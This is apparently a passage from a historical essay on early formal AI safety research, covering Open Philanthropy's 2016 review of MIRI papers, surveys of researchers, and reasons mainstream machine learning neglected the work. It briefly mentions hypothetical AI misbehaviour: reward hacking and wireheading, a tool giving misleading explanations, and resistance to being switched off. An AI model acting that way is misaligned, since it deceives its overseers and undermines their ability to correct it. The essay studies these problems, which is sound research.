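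Yudkowsky replied to the point about tools that plenty of software acts without asking anyone. Cars adjust their own fuel mix, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. He added that a tool's advice can also be misleading. If it recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, biologists may be unable to check the claim. If designers score the tool only on the outcome, a false explanation may score higher than a true one because it gets people to act. He concluded that a safe tool would need much the same mathematical expertise as a safe agent.

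Karnofsky later changed his mind on two points, as he explained in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*. Progress in reinforcement learning had persuaded him that agents might be easier to build than tools. He also reinterpreted the lack of endorsements, which in 2012 he had taken as a sign that computer scientists had strong counterarguments but were not bothering to publish them. By early 2015, after talking to researchers and watching the response to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, he believed that no such arguments existed and that no established field had the relevant expertise. Missing endorsements are therefore weak evidence, because experts may be silent about an idea whether they have rejected it or never considered it.

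### How Open Philanthropy ran its 2016 review

In 2016, Open Philanthropy paid experts to review the five results that MIRI had submitted. Two of its four technical advisers read each of the four written papers. The advisers were Paul Christiano, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, and Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from eight outside academics. Seven of them reviewed the four papers, with two reviewers for each of three papers and one for the fourth. Daniel Dewey separately spent his 100 hours on whether the research agenda mattered for safety. The advisers and the staff responsible for the grant then met for a day to compare their impressions.

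The reviewers received a slightly different selection of papers from the one MIRI had intended. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, reproduced an email he had sent before the reviews began, in which he explained that he had meant two of the papers to count as a single result. His list had also included a paper by Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein on agents that predict each other, which Open Philanthropy left out. He gave that paper at least a 40% chance of impressing outside reviewers, more than any paper they received.

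Advisers and outside reviewers found the progress "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", with the notable exception of a paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar. The advisers compared the total reviewed output with what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years, and added that a supervised student would get substantially more done in that time.

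The advisers generally did not think that solving the agenda's problems would be crucial for reducing the risks. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI (AI that changes society on a very large scale) within 20 years. Their main doubt concerned the method that developers have since used to build the most capable systems. But Open Philanthropy called its judgement on the work's relevance "particularly tentative", and some advisers thought that versions of the research could be very valuable if done well.

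### What the reviewers wrote about each paper

Open Philanthropy published most of the reviews of three papers without the reviewers' names. They are more varied than the overall verdict suggests.

Fallenstein and Kumar worked in HOL, a logic used by programs that check mathematical proofs. Software might install a new version of itself only after proving that version safe, and the new version would have to check its successor in the same way. Fallenstein and Kumar built a tool meant to support any chosen number of these layers of checking. Each extra layer requires a further assumption that a certain very large set exists, much like the added axioms in the work on tiling agents.

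The outside reviewer in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) knew of no earlier system that could do this in a general-purpose logic. The reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately, though one of them could probably finish the programming in well under a year. However, Fallenstein and Kumar had not tried the method on any self-updating software, and apparently had not built the proof checker inside HOL that such software would need.

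The two advisers who read the paper were less sure that it addressed a real problem. One thought that a machine reasoning with probabilities could learn to trust itself from the kind of evidence people use to judge their own reliability. The other expected future AI to rely mostly on rules of thumb, with logic as an occasional aid, and pointed out that a large finite number of layers might be enough anyway. The first adviser rated the work about as promising as other safety research, and the second rated it less promising than usual.

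*Inductive Coherence*, by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, describes a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements and refine them in stages. One outside reviewer objected that the method's running time grows doubly exponentially with the stage number. If stage n takes 2 to the power 2ⁿ steps, stage 5 takes about 4 billion and stage 10 takes more than 10³⁰⁸. The reviewer also suspected that there was no general way to tell how close the current estimate was to its final value. After glancing at two or three other MIRI papers, the reviewer wrote that the researchers were smart but had "no real computer science sensibilities". The reviewer was still enthusiastic about the general area.

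An adviser objected that the theorem guarantees good probabilities only eventually, while safety depends on what a system does after limited computation. A program could satisfy the theorem and still be certain of something false today, provided it would correct the mistake given more time. Conversely, a program could miss many patterns and still be safe if it accurately estimated its own uncertainty. The same objection applies to many formal results of the period.

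This adviser preferred work like double Q-learning, which corrects an upward bias in Q-learning. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, but the agent's estimate of each is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. Q-learning uses the higher estimate, which is 1 in three cases out of four and −1 in the other, so its average estimate is 0.5. Double Q-learning keeps two independent sets of estimates, chooses the action with one set and takes its value from the other, which brings the average to the correct value of 0. Soares agreed that this was good research but thought mainstream researchers would do it without MIRI's help.

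The third paper, *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, is about learning to predict the results of computations that take longer and longer to finish. If the nth answer arrives after about eⁿ steps, a learner has seen only six answers after 1,000 steps and 13 after a million. With so little feedback, no method is guaranteed to do as well as the best prediction rule available to it. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor therefore assume that one of the available rules makes the best possible predictions, and show how a learner can come to match it.

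This paper fared worst. One reviewer thought an expert could reproduce the results in a couple of weeks, plus a month or two to write a correct proof. The other thought a competent graduate student would need "a day or two". The first reviewer also found gaps in the proof of an important lemma and wrote that its validity "cannot be established" as it stood, though it could probably be repaired. Soares accepted that the proof was "a bit lax", and Taylor published clarifications. But Soares rejected the same reviewer's suggestion that a simple standard method might work, because the paper contains an example in which that method repeatedly fails.

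### MIRI's forecasts and its reply

Before the reviews began, Nick Beckstead of Open Philanthropy asked MIRI to predict them. Soares gave probabilities but warned that he had not thought about them very hard.

| Paper | Forecast for outside reviews (good / middling / bad) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Fallenstein and Kumar | 10% / 65% / 25% | One strongly favourable review |
| *Optimal Predictors* | 25% / 35% / 40% | Very mixed |
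| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% / 60% / 20% | Two unimpressed reviewers |
| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 8% / 57% / 35% | Two critical reviews |

Soares was right that the last two papers would disappoint, but he was too pessimistic about the first. He also did not foresee the dispute over the proof. He had written that he would be quite surprised if anyone found serious technical flaws.

MIRI had also predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress, unless they had time for much more discussion. If MIRI was right, the reviews are only weak evidence about its progress. For example, if reviewers would be unimpressed 80% of the time when the progress was real and 90% of the time when it was not (both numbers are invented), a reader who was 50% confident that the progress was real should drop only to 47%.

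The same reasoning implies that MIRI's work is very hard for an outsider to assess, but it only partly fits the evidence. The review of Fallenstein and Kumar shows that a specialist unfamiliar with the work could recognise its quality and its connection to self-updating software. Dewey wrote in 2017 that reviewers had generally described the papers' questions and conclusions accurately, which is evidence that the reviewers had not simply misunderstood the papers.

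Replying for MIRI, Soares agreed that neither of the two weakest papers was very compelling alone, but said that combining them was interesting. One paper's method keeps probabilities consistent with logic, so two contradictory statements never get probabilities that add up to more than 1. The other's learns patterns, such as the roughly equal frequency of each digit in π. The simplest versions of the two methods were incompatible, and the attempt to combine them led to logical induction, MIRI's market-based method for assigning probabilities to unproved statements. The outside academics could not take this into account because nobody had shown them logical induction.

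Soares accepted much of the criticism about relevance. He agreed that practical AI would almost certainly not be based on logic, and that people would probably never prove strong claims about the systems they built. He thought his real disagreement with the advisers was that he was more pessimistic about making very capable AI safe without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and more hopeful that basic research could change which kind of AI people built first. He also argued that a rule of thumb will probably fail if the ideal method it approximates fails. The reviews could not settle these questions, because a reader can judge a proof correct and difficult without knowing what future AI will look like.

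Yudkowsky rejected difficulty as a standard for judging the work. In comments reproduced by Soares and written before the reviews, he argued that progress in AI safety consisted mainly of stating problems clearly. His example was Armstrong's first proposal for utility indifference, which he said "completely failed to work" but turned a joke about who would dare to hold the off switch into an open problem that a graduate student could study. He expected the ideas that eventually worked to be simple enough for a reviewer to think they were obvious. This is a reasonable warning against judging papers by how clever they look. But confused research can also produce simple papers, so an evaluator would need another way to tell which simple papers are useful.

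### Logical induction and the 2017 grant

The full paper on logical induction came out soon after the first grant and was better received. Open Philanthropy received a very positive review from a machine learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and generally regarded in the field as outstanding. It had not previously found anyone with comparable qualifications who was so enthusiastic about MIRI's technical work. This review was a main reason for the much larger grant in 2017. Another was that Open Philanthropy had since made grants to other groups, so a large sum for MIRI would look less like a special endorsement.

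Open Philanthropy made the bigger grant even though most of its advisers' opinions and arguments still left it sceptical. It had become more confident that the research had at least a "nontrivial chance" of proving extremely valuable. One anonymous review is weak evidence of a general change in expert opinion, though it could reasonably persuade a funder willing to take risks. The grant also settled a $1,000 bet made in the comments on MIRI's 2016 fundraising post, where a critic had wagered against Carl Shulman that Open Philanthropy's next review would be no more favourable. The critic later conceded.

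Dewey was still doubtful in 2017, when he put the chance that the agent foundations work would be very helpful at about 10%, given the other safety research that people were likely to do. He was more optimistic about other parts of MIRI's work. AI researchers had shown much more interest in corrigibility and in how to specify an AI's values, and a few philosophers whose judgement he trusted thought highly of its decision theory. The 2016 verdict therefore does not apply to all of MIRI's research, let alone to papers from Canberra or Oxford.

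### What the surveys asked

No comparable review exists for the other groups. Two broader surveys of AI researchers measured opinions about the danger of AI, not about the papers.

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom reported the earlier survey in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They approached 549 people in 2012 and 2013, and 170 replied. On average, respondents gave an 18% probability that the long-run effect of human-level machine intelligence would be extremely bad. However, 72 of the 170 had attended the Oxford AGI conferences, where the subject was on the programme. The 29 respondents from a list of the 100 most cited AI authors gave an average of only 8%.

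Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed a more representative group in 2016 and published the results as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). They contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at the previous year's NIPS and ICML conferences, and 352 responded. The median respondent gave a 5% probability to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. The survey also presented Stuart Russell's argument that a highly capable system might do great harm by pursuing a badly specified goal. About 70% said this was at least a moderately important problem, but more than 60% thought working on it at the time was less valuable than working on other problems in AI.

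Those last two answers are probably the best available evidence of mainstream opinion at the end of the period. Most respondents neither dismissed the problem nor considered it urgent. Only about a fifth of the authors replied, and people who already cared about the subject may have been more likely to reply. Neither survey included questions about AIXI, utility indifference or any other formal approach, so respondents who worried about AI may still have thought the mathematics was useless.

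### Where the papers appeared and who cited them

Publication records show what people did rather than what they said in a survey. The table lists 16 formal safety papers from 2010 to 2015 and the outlet each had reached by the end of 2015. The selection is a matter of judgement, and includes the papers that introduced the main models but leaves out general learning theory and research agendas.

| Outlet | Papers | Number |
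|---|---|---|
| AGI conferences | Ring and Orseau on delusion; Orseau and Ring on mortality and on embedded agents; Dewey on value learning; Hibbard on the two-stage agent; Fallenstein and Soares on self-reference | 6 |
| AAAI workshops | Cooperating programs; corrigibility; Armstrong on changing goals; Hibbard on self-modelling agents | 4 |
| Meetings on logic or computer-checked proof | Reflective oracles; Fallenstein and Kumar | 2 |
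| *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* | Hibbard on model-based utility functions | 1 |
| Report, preprint or forum draft only | Armstrong on utility indifference; de Blanc on ontological crises; Yudkowsky and Herreshoff on tiling agents | 3 |
| NIPS or ICML | None | 0 |

Including Hutter's general theory would add at most one ICML paper to the last row. None of these 16 papers appeared in the proceedings of the two main machine learning conferences.

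The zero count for NIPS and ICML leaves out rejected submissions, so it does not show whether the conferences turned the papers down or never received them. MIRI did receive reviews from one large AI conference, IJCAI, and Soares based his forecast for *Inductive Coherence* on them. By his account, the reviewers found the mathematics correct but its difficulty and purpose unclear. A cut-off date also excludes papers that took longer to reach a venue. Soares's *The Value Learning Problem* came out as a technical report in January 2015 and reached an IJCAI workshop only in 2016, according to MIRI's record of revisions.

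Citation counts are a less certain guide. The low Scopus totals for Everitt's two AGI-16 papers, both under 25, fit Hibbard's complaint that people had largely forgotten his prize-winning paper. But Scopus does not index forum posts and misses many preprints, where much of the discussion took place. Its totals also count a citation from a colleague in Canberra the same as one from a stranger at NIPS. Measuring influence on mainstream machine learning would require checking who wrote the citing papers and whether they used the result or only mentioned it.

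## Why mainstream machine learning paid little attention

Machine learning researchers in 2016 were generally not hostile to work on AI risk. When Grace and colleagues surveyed authors from NIPS and ICML, 48% wanted society to give research on minimising the risks of AI a higher priority, and only 12% wanted a lower one. Yet few of them seem to have taken up the formal papers, and none of the main ones from 2010 to 2015 appeared at either conference.

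People involved at the time have offered at least eight explanations, and several could be true at once. Comparing bodies of work that differ in some respects but not others helps in judging these explanations.

| Work | What it analysed | Where it appeared | Main funding | Reception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANU's general theory | Ideal agents, many of which no computer can run | Established theory venues | Public | Regular acceptance and a student prize |
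| ANU's safety papers of 2016 | Ideal agents | An AGI conference | Mainly public | Few citations |
| MIRI's agent foundations | Ideal reasoners and agents | Mostly preprints, reports and forums | Private donors | Mostly unimpressed reviewers, with two exceptions |
| Corrigibility | An agent with an off button | An AAAI workshop | Private donors and FHI's mixed funding | Later interest from AI researchers |
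| *Safely Interruptible Agents* | Two standard algorithms and an ideal agent | UAI | Google and a private grant | A selective venue and press coverage |

### Nothing to run and nothing to measure

Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing theorist, knew about the AI alignment community from about 2006 but kept his distance until 2022. He explained in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* (2022) that he was willing to suppose a superintelligent AI might one day kill everyone. His main objection was that he didn't see what he could do about it. He thought any science needs either experiments or a rigorous mathematical theory to progress, because otherwise researchers can't tell when they have gone wrong. Alignment seemed to him to have neither, and he feared that people in such a field would work on whatever its leaders called important.

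Aaronson's description fit most safety writing in 2006, but by 2016 there were plenty of theorems. That year, MIRI recommended his blog as one of two for discussion of logical induction. He may have been thinking mainly of the earlier years, or the theorems may not have met his standard. Quantum computing theorists also prove results about a machine that doesn't yet exist at full scale, but physicists agree on the laws it would obey. A theorem about AIXI is useful for safety only if future AI resembles AIXI in the relevant ways, which no proof can establish.

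The Canberra group's record shows that reviewers didn't object to abstraction itself. UAI and COLT each accepted a paper on AIXI in 2015, according to ML Anthology, and Leike won his student prize a year later.

Much of the group's work appeared at Algorithmic Learning Theory, a conference where people expect theorems, but acceptance there did not guarantee readers elsewhere in machine learning. Many other researchers in the field judged a method by comparing it with its rivals on a shared test. A paper on the delusion box contained no program or score for them to compare.

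Everitt was first author of two papers at AGI-16, one on wireheading and one on self-modification. The wireheading paper included an experiment and has about twice as many citations in Scopus as the self-modification paper, which did not include one. The difference is consistent with experiments attracting readers, but the papers have so few citations that it could easily be due to chance, and the subject could also explain it.

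Some researchers outside the mainstream also had doubts about the approach. In their 2012–13 survey, Müller and Bostrom asked which research approaches might contribute most to machines that could do most human jobs, and let respondents choose several. About 48% chose cognitive science and 40% chose artificial neural networks. Only 21% chose algorithmic complexity theory, the mathematics behind AIXI, and the same share chose logic-based systems, the closest option to MIRI's work on proofs. Apart from one large difference over copying brains into computers, Müller and Bostrom found no significant differences between the groups they surveyed. So people who attended AGI conferences, and took the goal of general AI seriously, don't seem to have been much keener on this mathematics than the other groups.

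### "Overpopulation on Mars"

The best-known dismissal came from Andrew Ng, who had worked on AI at Stanford and Google before becoming chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu. Ng compared preventing AI from turning evil to combating overpopulation on Mars in a 2015 interview for Splinter's *The case against killer robots*. He said it might be a serious problem in hundreds of years, but working on it now was unproductive. He repeated the comparison the following March, as Higginbotham reported in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (2016).

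Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, took a milder position. According to a summary in the 2015 forum thread *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, LeCun said that human-level AI was not near but would raise important issues once it was near. He thought people should discuss the risk but not act on it yet, partly because the public already overestimated it.

Ng's comparison combines a forecast that dangerous AI is very far off with a claim that nobody can do useful work on it yet. As he put it, "I don't know how to productively work on that". A person can reject the forecast and still accept the claim. Aaronson once thought it was absurd to expect more computing power to produce human-level intelligence by the 2020s, and he later admitted that this idea had been closer to the truth than most people expected. But he said he had stayed away from the subject mainly because it lacked a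 workable research programme.

Ng's forecast was also not typical. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the median respondent among the most-cited AI authors gave a 50% chance that machines could do most human jobs by 2050. The median for people at the Oxford AGI conferences was 2040, only ten years earlier. In 2016 the NIPS and ICML authors gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task within 45 years, and a 10% chance of this happening within nine.

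These opinions weren't very firm. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. This is logically much the same question, but the average forecast for a 50% chance rose from 45 years to 122. Many researchers probably had no settled view of the date, so a considered forecast is unlikely to be what kept most of them away from AI safety.

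Survey respondents disagreed more about what would happen after machines reached human level than about when they would reach it. Müller and Bostrom asked how likely it was that machines would greatly surpass people within 30 years of reaching roughly human level. The median answer was 90% among people at the AGI conferences and 50% among the most-cited authors. Someone who expects slow progress after that point can reasonably plan to solve the safety problems then. This expectation may explain more of the neglect than the predicted date of human-level AI does.

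The 2016 survey also suggests a way to test whether researchers neglected safety because advanced AI seemed remote. Researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia expected machines to outperform people at every task in 30 years, while those who had been undergraduates in North America expected it in 74. If remoteness caused the neglect, the first group should have been more willing to work on safety.

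Safety researchers' reply to Ng resembled Legg's 2008 warning against waiting. MIRI wrote in 2016 that smarter-than-human machines could be 15 or 150 years away, and that progress would probably speed up as machines approached human ability, leaving little time to change the direction of research. The Mars comparison works only if there is plenty of warning, since a colony would fill up slowly and visibly. This reply answers Ng's forecast and gives researchers a reason to start early, but it doesn't show that any particular theorem will help.

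### The pull of deep learning

From 2012, machine learning researchers had a method that kept producing new results. Two-thirds of respondents to the 2016 survey said progress had been faster in the second half of their careers, while 10% said it had been faster in the first half. The median career was six years long, so the typical respondent had entered the field in about 2010 and spent most of their career during this boom.

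The systems they built also made the formal problems look less urgent. Ng wrote in *Chief Scientist at Baidu,Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat* that almost all the economic and social value of deep learning still came from supervised learning. In supervised learning, a program learns from examples with the right answers attached, such as labelled photographs. A program that labels photographs has no obvious way to tamper with its score or stop somebody switching it off. DeepMind's Atari program chose actions, but only moves in a game.

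The neglect began before the deep learning boom, however. Legg called the subject "almost taboo" four years before the boom, and SIAI had existed since 2000. The boom may have prolonged the neglect, but it also helped end it. Aaronson said in 2022 that systems such as GPT-3 had changed his mind because people could now try out safety measures and see whether they worked. In an earlier discussion on his blog, he had said he would need a technical question that he might be able to answer. Leike, by then at OpenAI, read this and recruited him. *AI Safety and Theoretical Computer Science* (Aaronson, 2024) described progress on AI safety as "almost entirely empirical".

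### The stigma of "AGI"

In about 2002, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin needed a title for a book on human-level AI. They rejected "Real AI" as too controversial, and Legg suggested "artificial general intelligence". That phrase soon got a bad reputation too. Hannah Fry, the host of Google DeepMind's podcast, recalled that Legg had been talking about AGI when it was still considered, in his words, "the lunatic fringe". Hodson describes Hassabis stalling before he said the phrase at the Singularity Summit in August 2010, although the audience was one of the friendliest he could have found. Müller and Bostrom left the phrase out of their questionnaire because it would have linked their survey to particular groups and opinions.

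Ng later described the same effect in his letter *Artificial General Intelligence: Hope or Hype?*, writing that hype had made many "respectable scientists shy away" from discussing AGI. He compared the situation to cold fusion, where repeated disappointments meant that even responsible scientists risked their reputations by raising the subject. But Ng had helped to organise a workshop on human-level AI at NeurIPS almost 17 years earlier, so the leading conference did not exclude the topic altogether.

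DeepMind is the clearest counterexample, because it openly aimed to build AGI and still recruited some of the best researchers in the field. Good results seem to have mattered more than the AGI label. A doctoral student with no results yet may well have chosen a more accepted subject. Such decisions don't appear in the published record, so the effect of the stigma is very hard to measure.

### Small venues and private money

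Early AI safety papers must have reached fewer readers because they appeared at small conferences and on forums. But it is difficult to tell cause from effect, because authors may have chosen these outlets after larger ones rejected their work, or because they expected rejection.

The field later grew despite its informal publishing. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh report in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) that there is still no peer-reviewed conference devoted only to AI safety, and that people often discuss the newest work in preprints and on blogs such as LessWrong, but they collected 1,780 papers on the subject up to July 2025. Many came from well-known companies and universities, whose preprints find readers wherever they appear, an advantage MIRI's preprints did not have.

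Private money freed MIRI from academic pressure to publish, so the institute had less need to learn what reviewers wanted. FHI was under that pressure in its early years, and Sandberg counts 40 journal papers between November 2005 and July 2007. He adds that a fair amount of this work may have served to fulfil grants. The pressure made FHI productive but did not lead to papers for machine learning conferences.

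Funding sources help explain where MIRI published, but not why machine learning researchers overlooked the formal work as a whole. Hutter had to persuade grant reviewers, yet his group's safety papers drew little notice. DeepMind published in leading venues even though it relied on private money.

MIRI's preference for neglected problems probably mattered more. Soares accepted that the problems it chose often looked intractable and unimportant from the usual point of view. An organisation that picks neglected problems should expect few readers at first, even if it chooses well.

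### MIRI's manner

Open Philanthropy wrote in 2016 that MIRI often communicated in "relatively idiosyncratic and undiplomatic ways". It believed this had made mainstream researchers more dismissive of the problem of aligning an AI's values with people's, and that some were reluctant to do technical work on AI risk for fear of being associated with MIRI. It also mentioned instances of unprofessional behaviour. Open Philanthropy was well placed to hear such complaints because it talked to researchers on both sides, but it gave no examples, so readers can't judge how common they were.

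The complaint doesn't apply to Hutter's group in Canberra, a conventional university group whose safety work attracted little attention even though its papers were conventional too. Corrigibility also counts against this explanation, because AI researchers took an interest in it although three of the original paper's four authors were from MIRI. MIRI's reputation could still have contributed, since anyone who avoided the whole subject for fear of being linked to MIRI would have ignored Hutter's students too.

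Open Philanthropy was also concerned that only one MIRI staff member, Jessica Taylor, had much hands-on experience of machine learning. It suspected that safety research works best when it stays close to the most advanced systems.

### Were the results good enough?

Most of the explanations so far concern why researchers did not read the papers. For the 2016 reviews, Open Philanthropy paid people to read MIRI papers, so venue and stigma were no longer obstacles, and most of these readers were still unimpressed. More exposure alone would probably not have been enough for the papers they read.

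Soares attributed much of the disagreement to "inferential distance", the number of steps a listener has to follow before a conclusion makes sense. MIRI had been thinking about these problems for over a decade, so its views depended on long chains of reasoning. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum found this explanation hard to accept because Dewey and Christiano had both worked with MIRI before, and Dewey had spent about 100 hours on its agenda. The critic thought it much more likely that MIRI was working on the wrong problems or not doing much good research, and said that its appeal to misunderstanding made it look "more like a mystical tradition than a research group".

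Soares admitted he had explained the agenda badly. Halfway through the review, a summary Dewey had written showed many misunderstandings that Soares had not noticed. But Soares knew the argument best, and his failure to get it across to a sympathetic expert in 100 hours is also some evidence that the argument itself was unclear.

Dewey rated MIRI's decision theory highly, but it had won fewer supporters among professional philosophers than he would have expected. He thought social factors probably explained this, which gave him a good reason not to treat neglect as proof that work was weak. He was less willing to explain the neglect of the rest of MIRI's agenda this way, because he had no comparable expert support for it. AI researchers' interest in other MIRI topics also suggests that they were judging the topics and not just the organisation.

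MIRI's main defence was that developers need basic theory before their systems become powerful. Soares gave the example of the programming language C, whose designers chose in the early 1970s to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length. This seemingly minor choice was still a major source of security flaws decades later, when changing it would have meant rewriting a vast amount of software. Soares expected early choices in the design of advanced AI to be similar, and hoped theory would help people make them well. The example shows that a small early choice can cause serious problems later, but not that theorists could have identified the important choice in advance, which is what MIRI was trying to do.

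Dewey looked for a case in which a complete theoretical description of ideal reasoning had helped anyone design or repair an AI system, and found none. The closest he came was hearing from two very accomplished machine learning researchers that AIXI, one such description, was a useful source of inspiration. Soares agreed that AIXI had had little influence. He thought this was partly because researchers already used the ideas it combines, such as preferring simple explanations and searching through a tree of possible moves, and gained little from seeing them put together.

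### What the cases can and cannot separate

The best-supported explanation for the neglect is that most researchers did not see how the results applied to anything they could build or test. Aaronson and Ng both described this obstacle, and Open Philanthropy's advisers raised a similar doubt about MIRI's agenda. The comparisons above rule out the simplest versions of several other explanations. Abstraction did not keep papers out of established venues, deep learning arrived too late to have started the neglect, and neither private money nor MIRI's manner can explain the neglect of work from Canberra.

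The relevance of the results is much harder to separate from their quality. Reviewers of MIRI's papers often doubted both, and nobody commissioned similar reviews of a strong but irrelevant paper or a weak but relevant one. *Safely Interruptible Agents* doesn't help much either. It covered algorithms that people already used, appeared at a selective conference and had an author at DeepMind, and any of these differences from earlier papers could have brought it readers. A fairer comparison would be with the two other papers from these groups at the same conference, UAI, that year, which didn't cover a standard algorithm. This would require finding out who cited each of the three papers and why.

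### The 2026 argument over AIXI

Researchers still disagree about whether AIXI is a useful model of real systems. In 2026 Cole Wyeth, who had helped correct the paper on agents that predict each other, was launching an AI safety organisation called AIXI Labs with several colleagues. They plan to study dangers and safeguards in variants of AIXI, then test the most promising ideas on agents that use large language models. Universities have largely abandoned algorithmic information theory in recent decades, and the founders suspect that this is why academic learning theory is of so little practical use for deep learning.

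Their case depends on the claim that agents which keep learning and pursue long-term rewards will come to resemble some version of AIXI as they grow more powerful. They admit this claim needs a more rigorous argument. They also point out that AIXI theory can at least describe environments with traps, which textbook reinforcement learning usually rules out by assumption.

In the discussion that followed, a critic replied that AIXI solves the wrong problem. AIXI takes its reward as given, whereas developers use reward as a signal to produce the behaviour they want. They first train a model on a lot of text, then reward it on limited tasks where people can judge the results fairly easily and the model has little chance to interfere with the reward. The critic expected developers to move to longer tasks only if the signal still worked. On this view, commercial pressure would steer AI away from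 becoming like AIXI.

The objection is strong against the basic form of AIXI, but Hutter's group had already started to answer it. In 2016, Everitt and Hutter proposed an agent that treats reward as evidence about what its designers want, which is close to the critic's description. The critic accepted that the mathematics behind AIXI might still be useful for studying such agents.

The remaining dispute is partly over a forecast of what developers will do, which no theorem can settle, but experiments could help resolve some of it. The critic asked to see a series of agents that get steadily better at working out what people want, until the last one ignores them and pursues its reward as AIXI would. Open Philanthropy's advisers had no systems in 2016 on which anyone could have tried this. AIXI Labs has such systems, and its founders have promised to publish what they find even if it counts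 against them.

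## How the work began to reach mainstream researchers, 2014–2016

Formal AI safety began to receive more attention in 2014. By mid-2016, researchers at Google, OpenAI and Berkeley were writing about problems previously studied mostly by MIRI, FHI and Hutter's group. They adopted some of the earlier ideas, reworked others from different starting points and left many unused.

### A bestseller

Public attention came first, with the publication of *Superintelligence* in 2014. Burden and colleagues report that Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised the book, and think the publicity may have contributed to the rapid growth in research and funding that followed. Sandberg recalls that FHI's income rose substantially after the book's success.

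According to Sandberg, people who built AI systems doubted that AI safety contained any real science, despite praise from Gates and Musk, and FHI's researchers began to publish regularly at AI conferences partly to answer these doubts. *Safely Interruptible Agents*, the 2016 paper with DeepMind, was one result.

Some senior researchers had taken an interest well before the book. In 2008 and 2009, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Bart Selman of Cornell chaired a panel on the long-term future of AI for AAAI, the main American AI society. The panel's report, quoted by Stuart Russell and colleagues, recorded "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion" but recommended more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems. Russell also gave the keynote at FHI's 2013 conference.

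### Puerto Rico

Those people met the formal safety researchers in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. The attendee biographies in the Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015) and the main text of Sandberg's history of FHI both give these dates. A photo caption in Sandberg's history mistakenly dates the meeting to January 2016.

About 80 people came to the conference. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists 11 members of the scientific organising committee, including Russell, Horvitz, Selman, Google's research director Peter Norvig and all three founders of DeepMind. None of the members came from MIRI, FHI or ANU. A machine learning professor would have found an invitation from this committee much harder to dismiss than one from MIRI.

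The organisers kept the press out and promised not to share anyone's remarks without permission. Most of the programme covered economics, law, and how and when people might build human-level AI. Bostrom, Selman, Musk and Jaan Tallinn spoke at a three-hour session on whether an intelligence explosion was "science or fiction", and Yudkowsky and Shane Legg sat on its panel. Armstrong, Dewey, Soares, Hibbard and Orseau also attended, but Hutter did not. Two other attendees, the young researchers Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, helped write the most influential safety paper of the following year.

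### The open letter and its research priorities

On 11 January 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". The first signatories included more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. Outlets including the BBC, CNBC and *The Independent* covered the letter (Galef, *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*, 2015). Nearly 7,000 people had signed by the time Russell and colleagues printed the letter in *AI Magazine* that winter, and the total later passed 11,000.

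The total is a poor measure of expert opinion, because the signatories included students, filmmakers and doctors. The early names are more informative, and include Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, three leaders of deep learning, as well as Yudkowsky, Fallenstein, Armstrong, Hibbard and Omohundro. But signing committed them to little. The letter doesn't mention superintelligence or human extinction, and its central demand is that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". LeCun could sign it and still think it was too early to act on the risks of human-level AI.

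In the attached list of research priorities, Russell, Dewey and Max Tegmark divided the technical work into four questions: whether engineers have built a system correctly (verification), whether they have built the right system (validity), whether outsiders can manipulate it (security), and whether people can still correct it once it is running (control). They asked each question first about systems such as self-driving cars and then about machines that might surpass people.

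"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" presented MIRI's problems as extensions of familiar engineering. It treated the Löbian obstacle, which limits how far an agent can trust a successor that uses the same logic, as a long-term problem in verification, and placed reasoning about unproved mathematics under validity. Its discussion of control adopted the word "corrigible" from the paper by Soares and colleagues and described work on the subject as tractable and useful. The paper appeared in AI Magazine, published by the main American AI society, whose readers had seen very little of this work before.

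### Five kinds of accident

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., June 2016) described what could go wrong with ordinary learning systems and left out machines that might surpass people. Three of its six authors worked at Google Brain, and the others were at OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. Four of the six were also the technical advisers on Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI that year.

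They defined an accident as unintended and harmful behaviour that results when designers give a machine learning system the wrong objective, take too little care over how it learns or make some other mistake in building it. They illustrated the five problems with an office cleaning robot:

| Problem | What the robot might do | Where the designers went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that route is faster | The objective ignores the vase |
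| Reward hacking | Close its eyes so that it sees no mess | The objective rewards the wrong thing |
| Scalable oversight | Throw away a phone as if it were a sweet wrapper | They can check its work only occasionally |
| Safe exploration | Put a wet mop in an electrical socket | They let it learn by dangerous trial and error |
| Distributional shift | Use harsh factory cleaners in an office | They trained it in a different setting |

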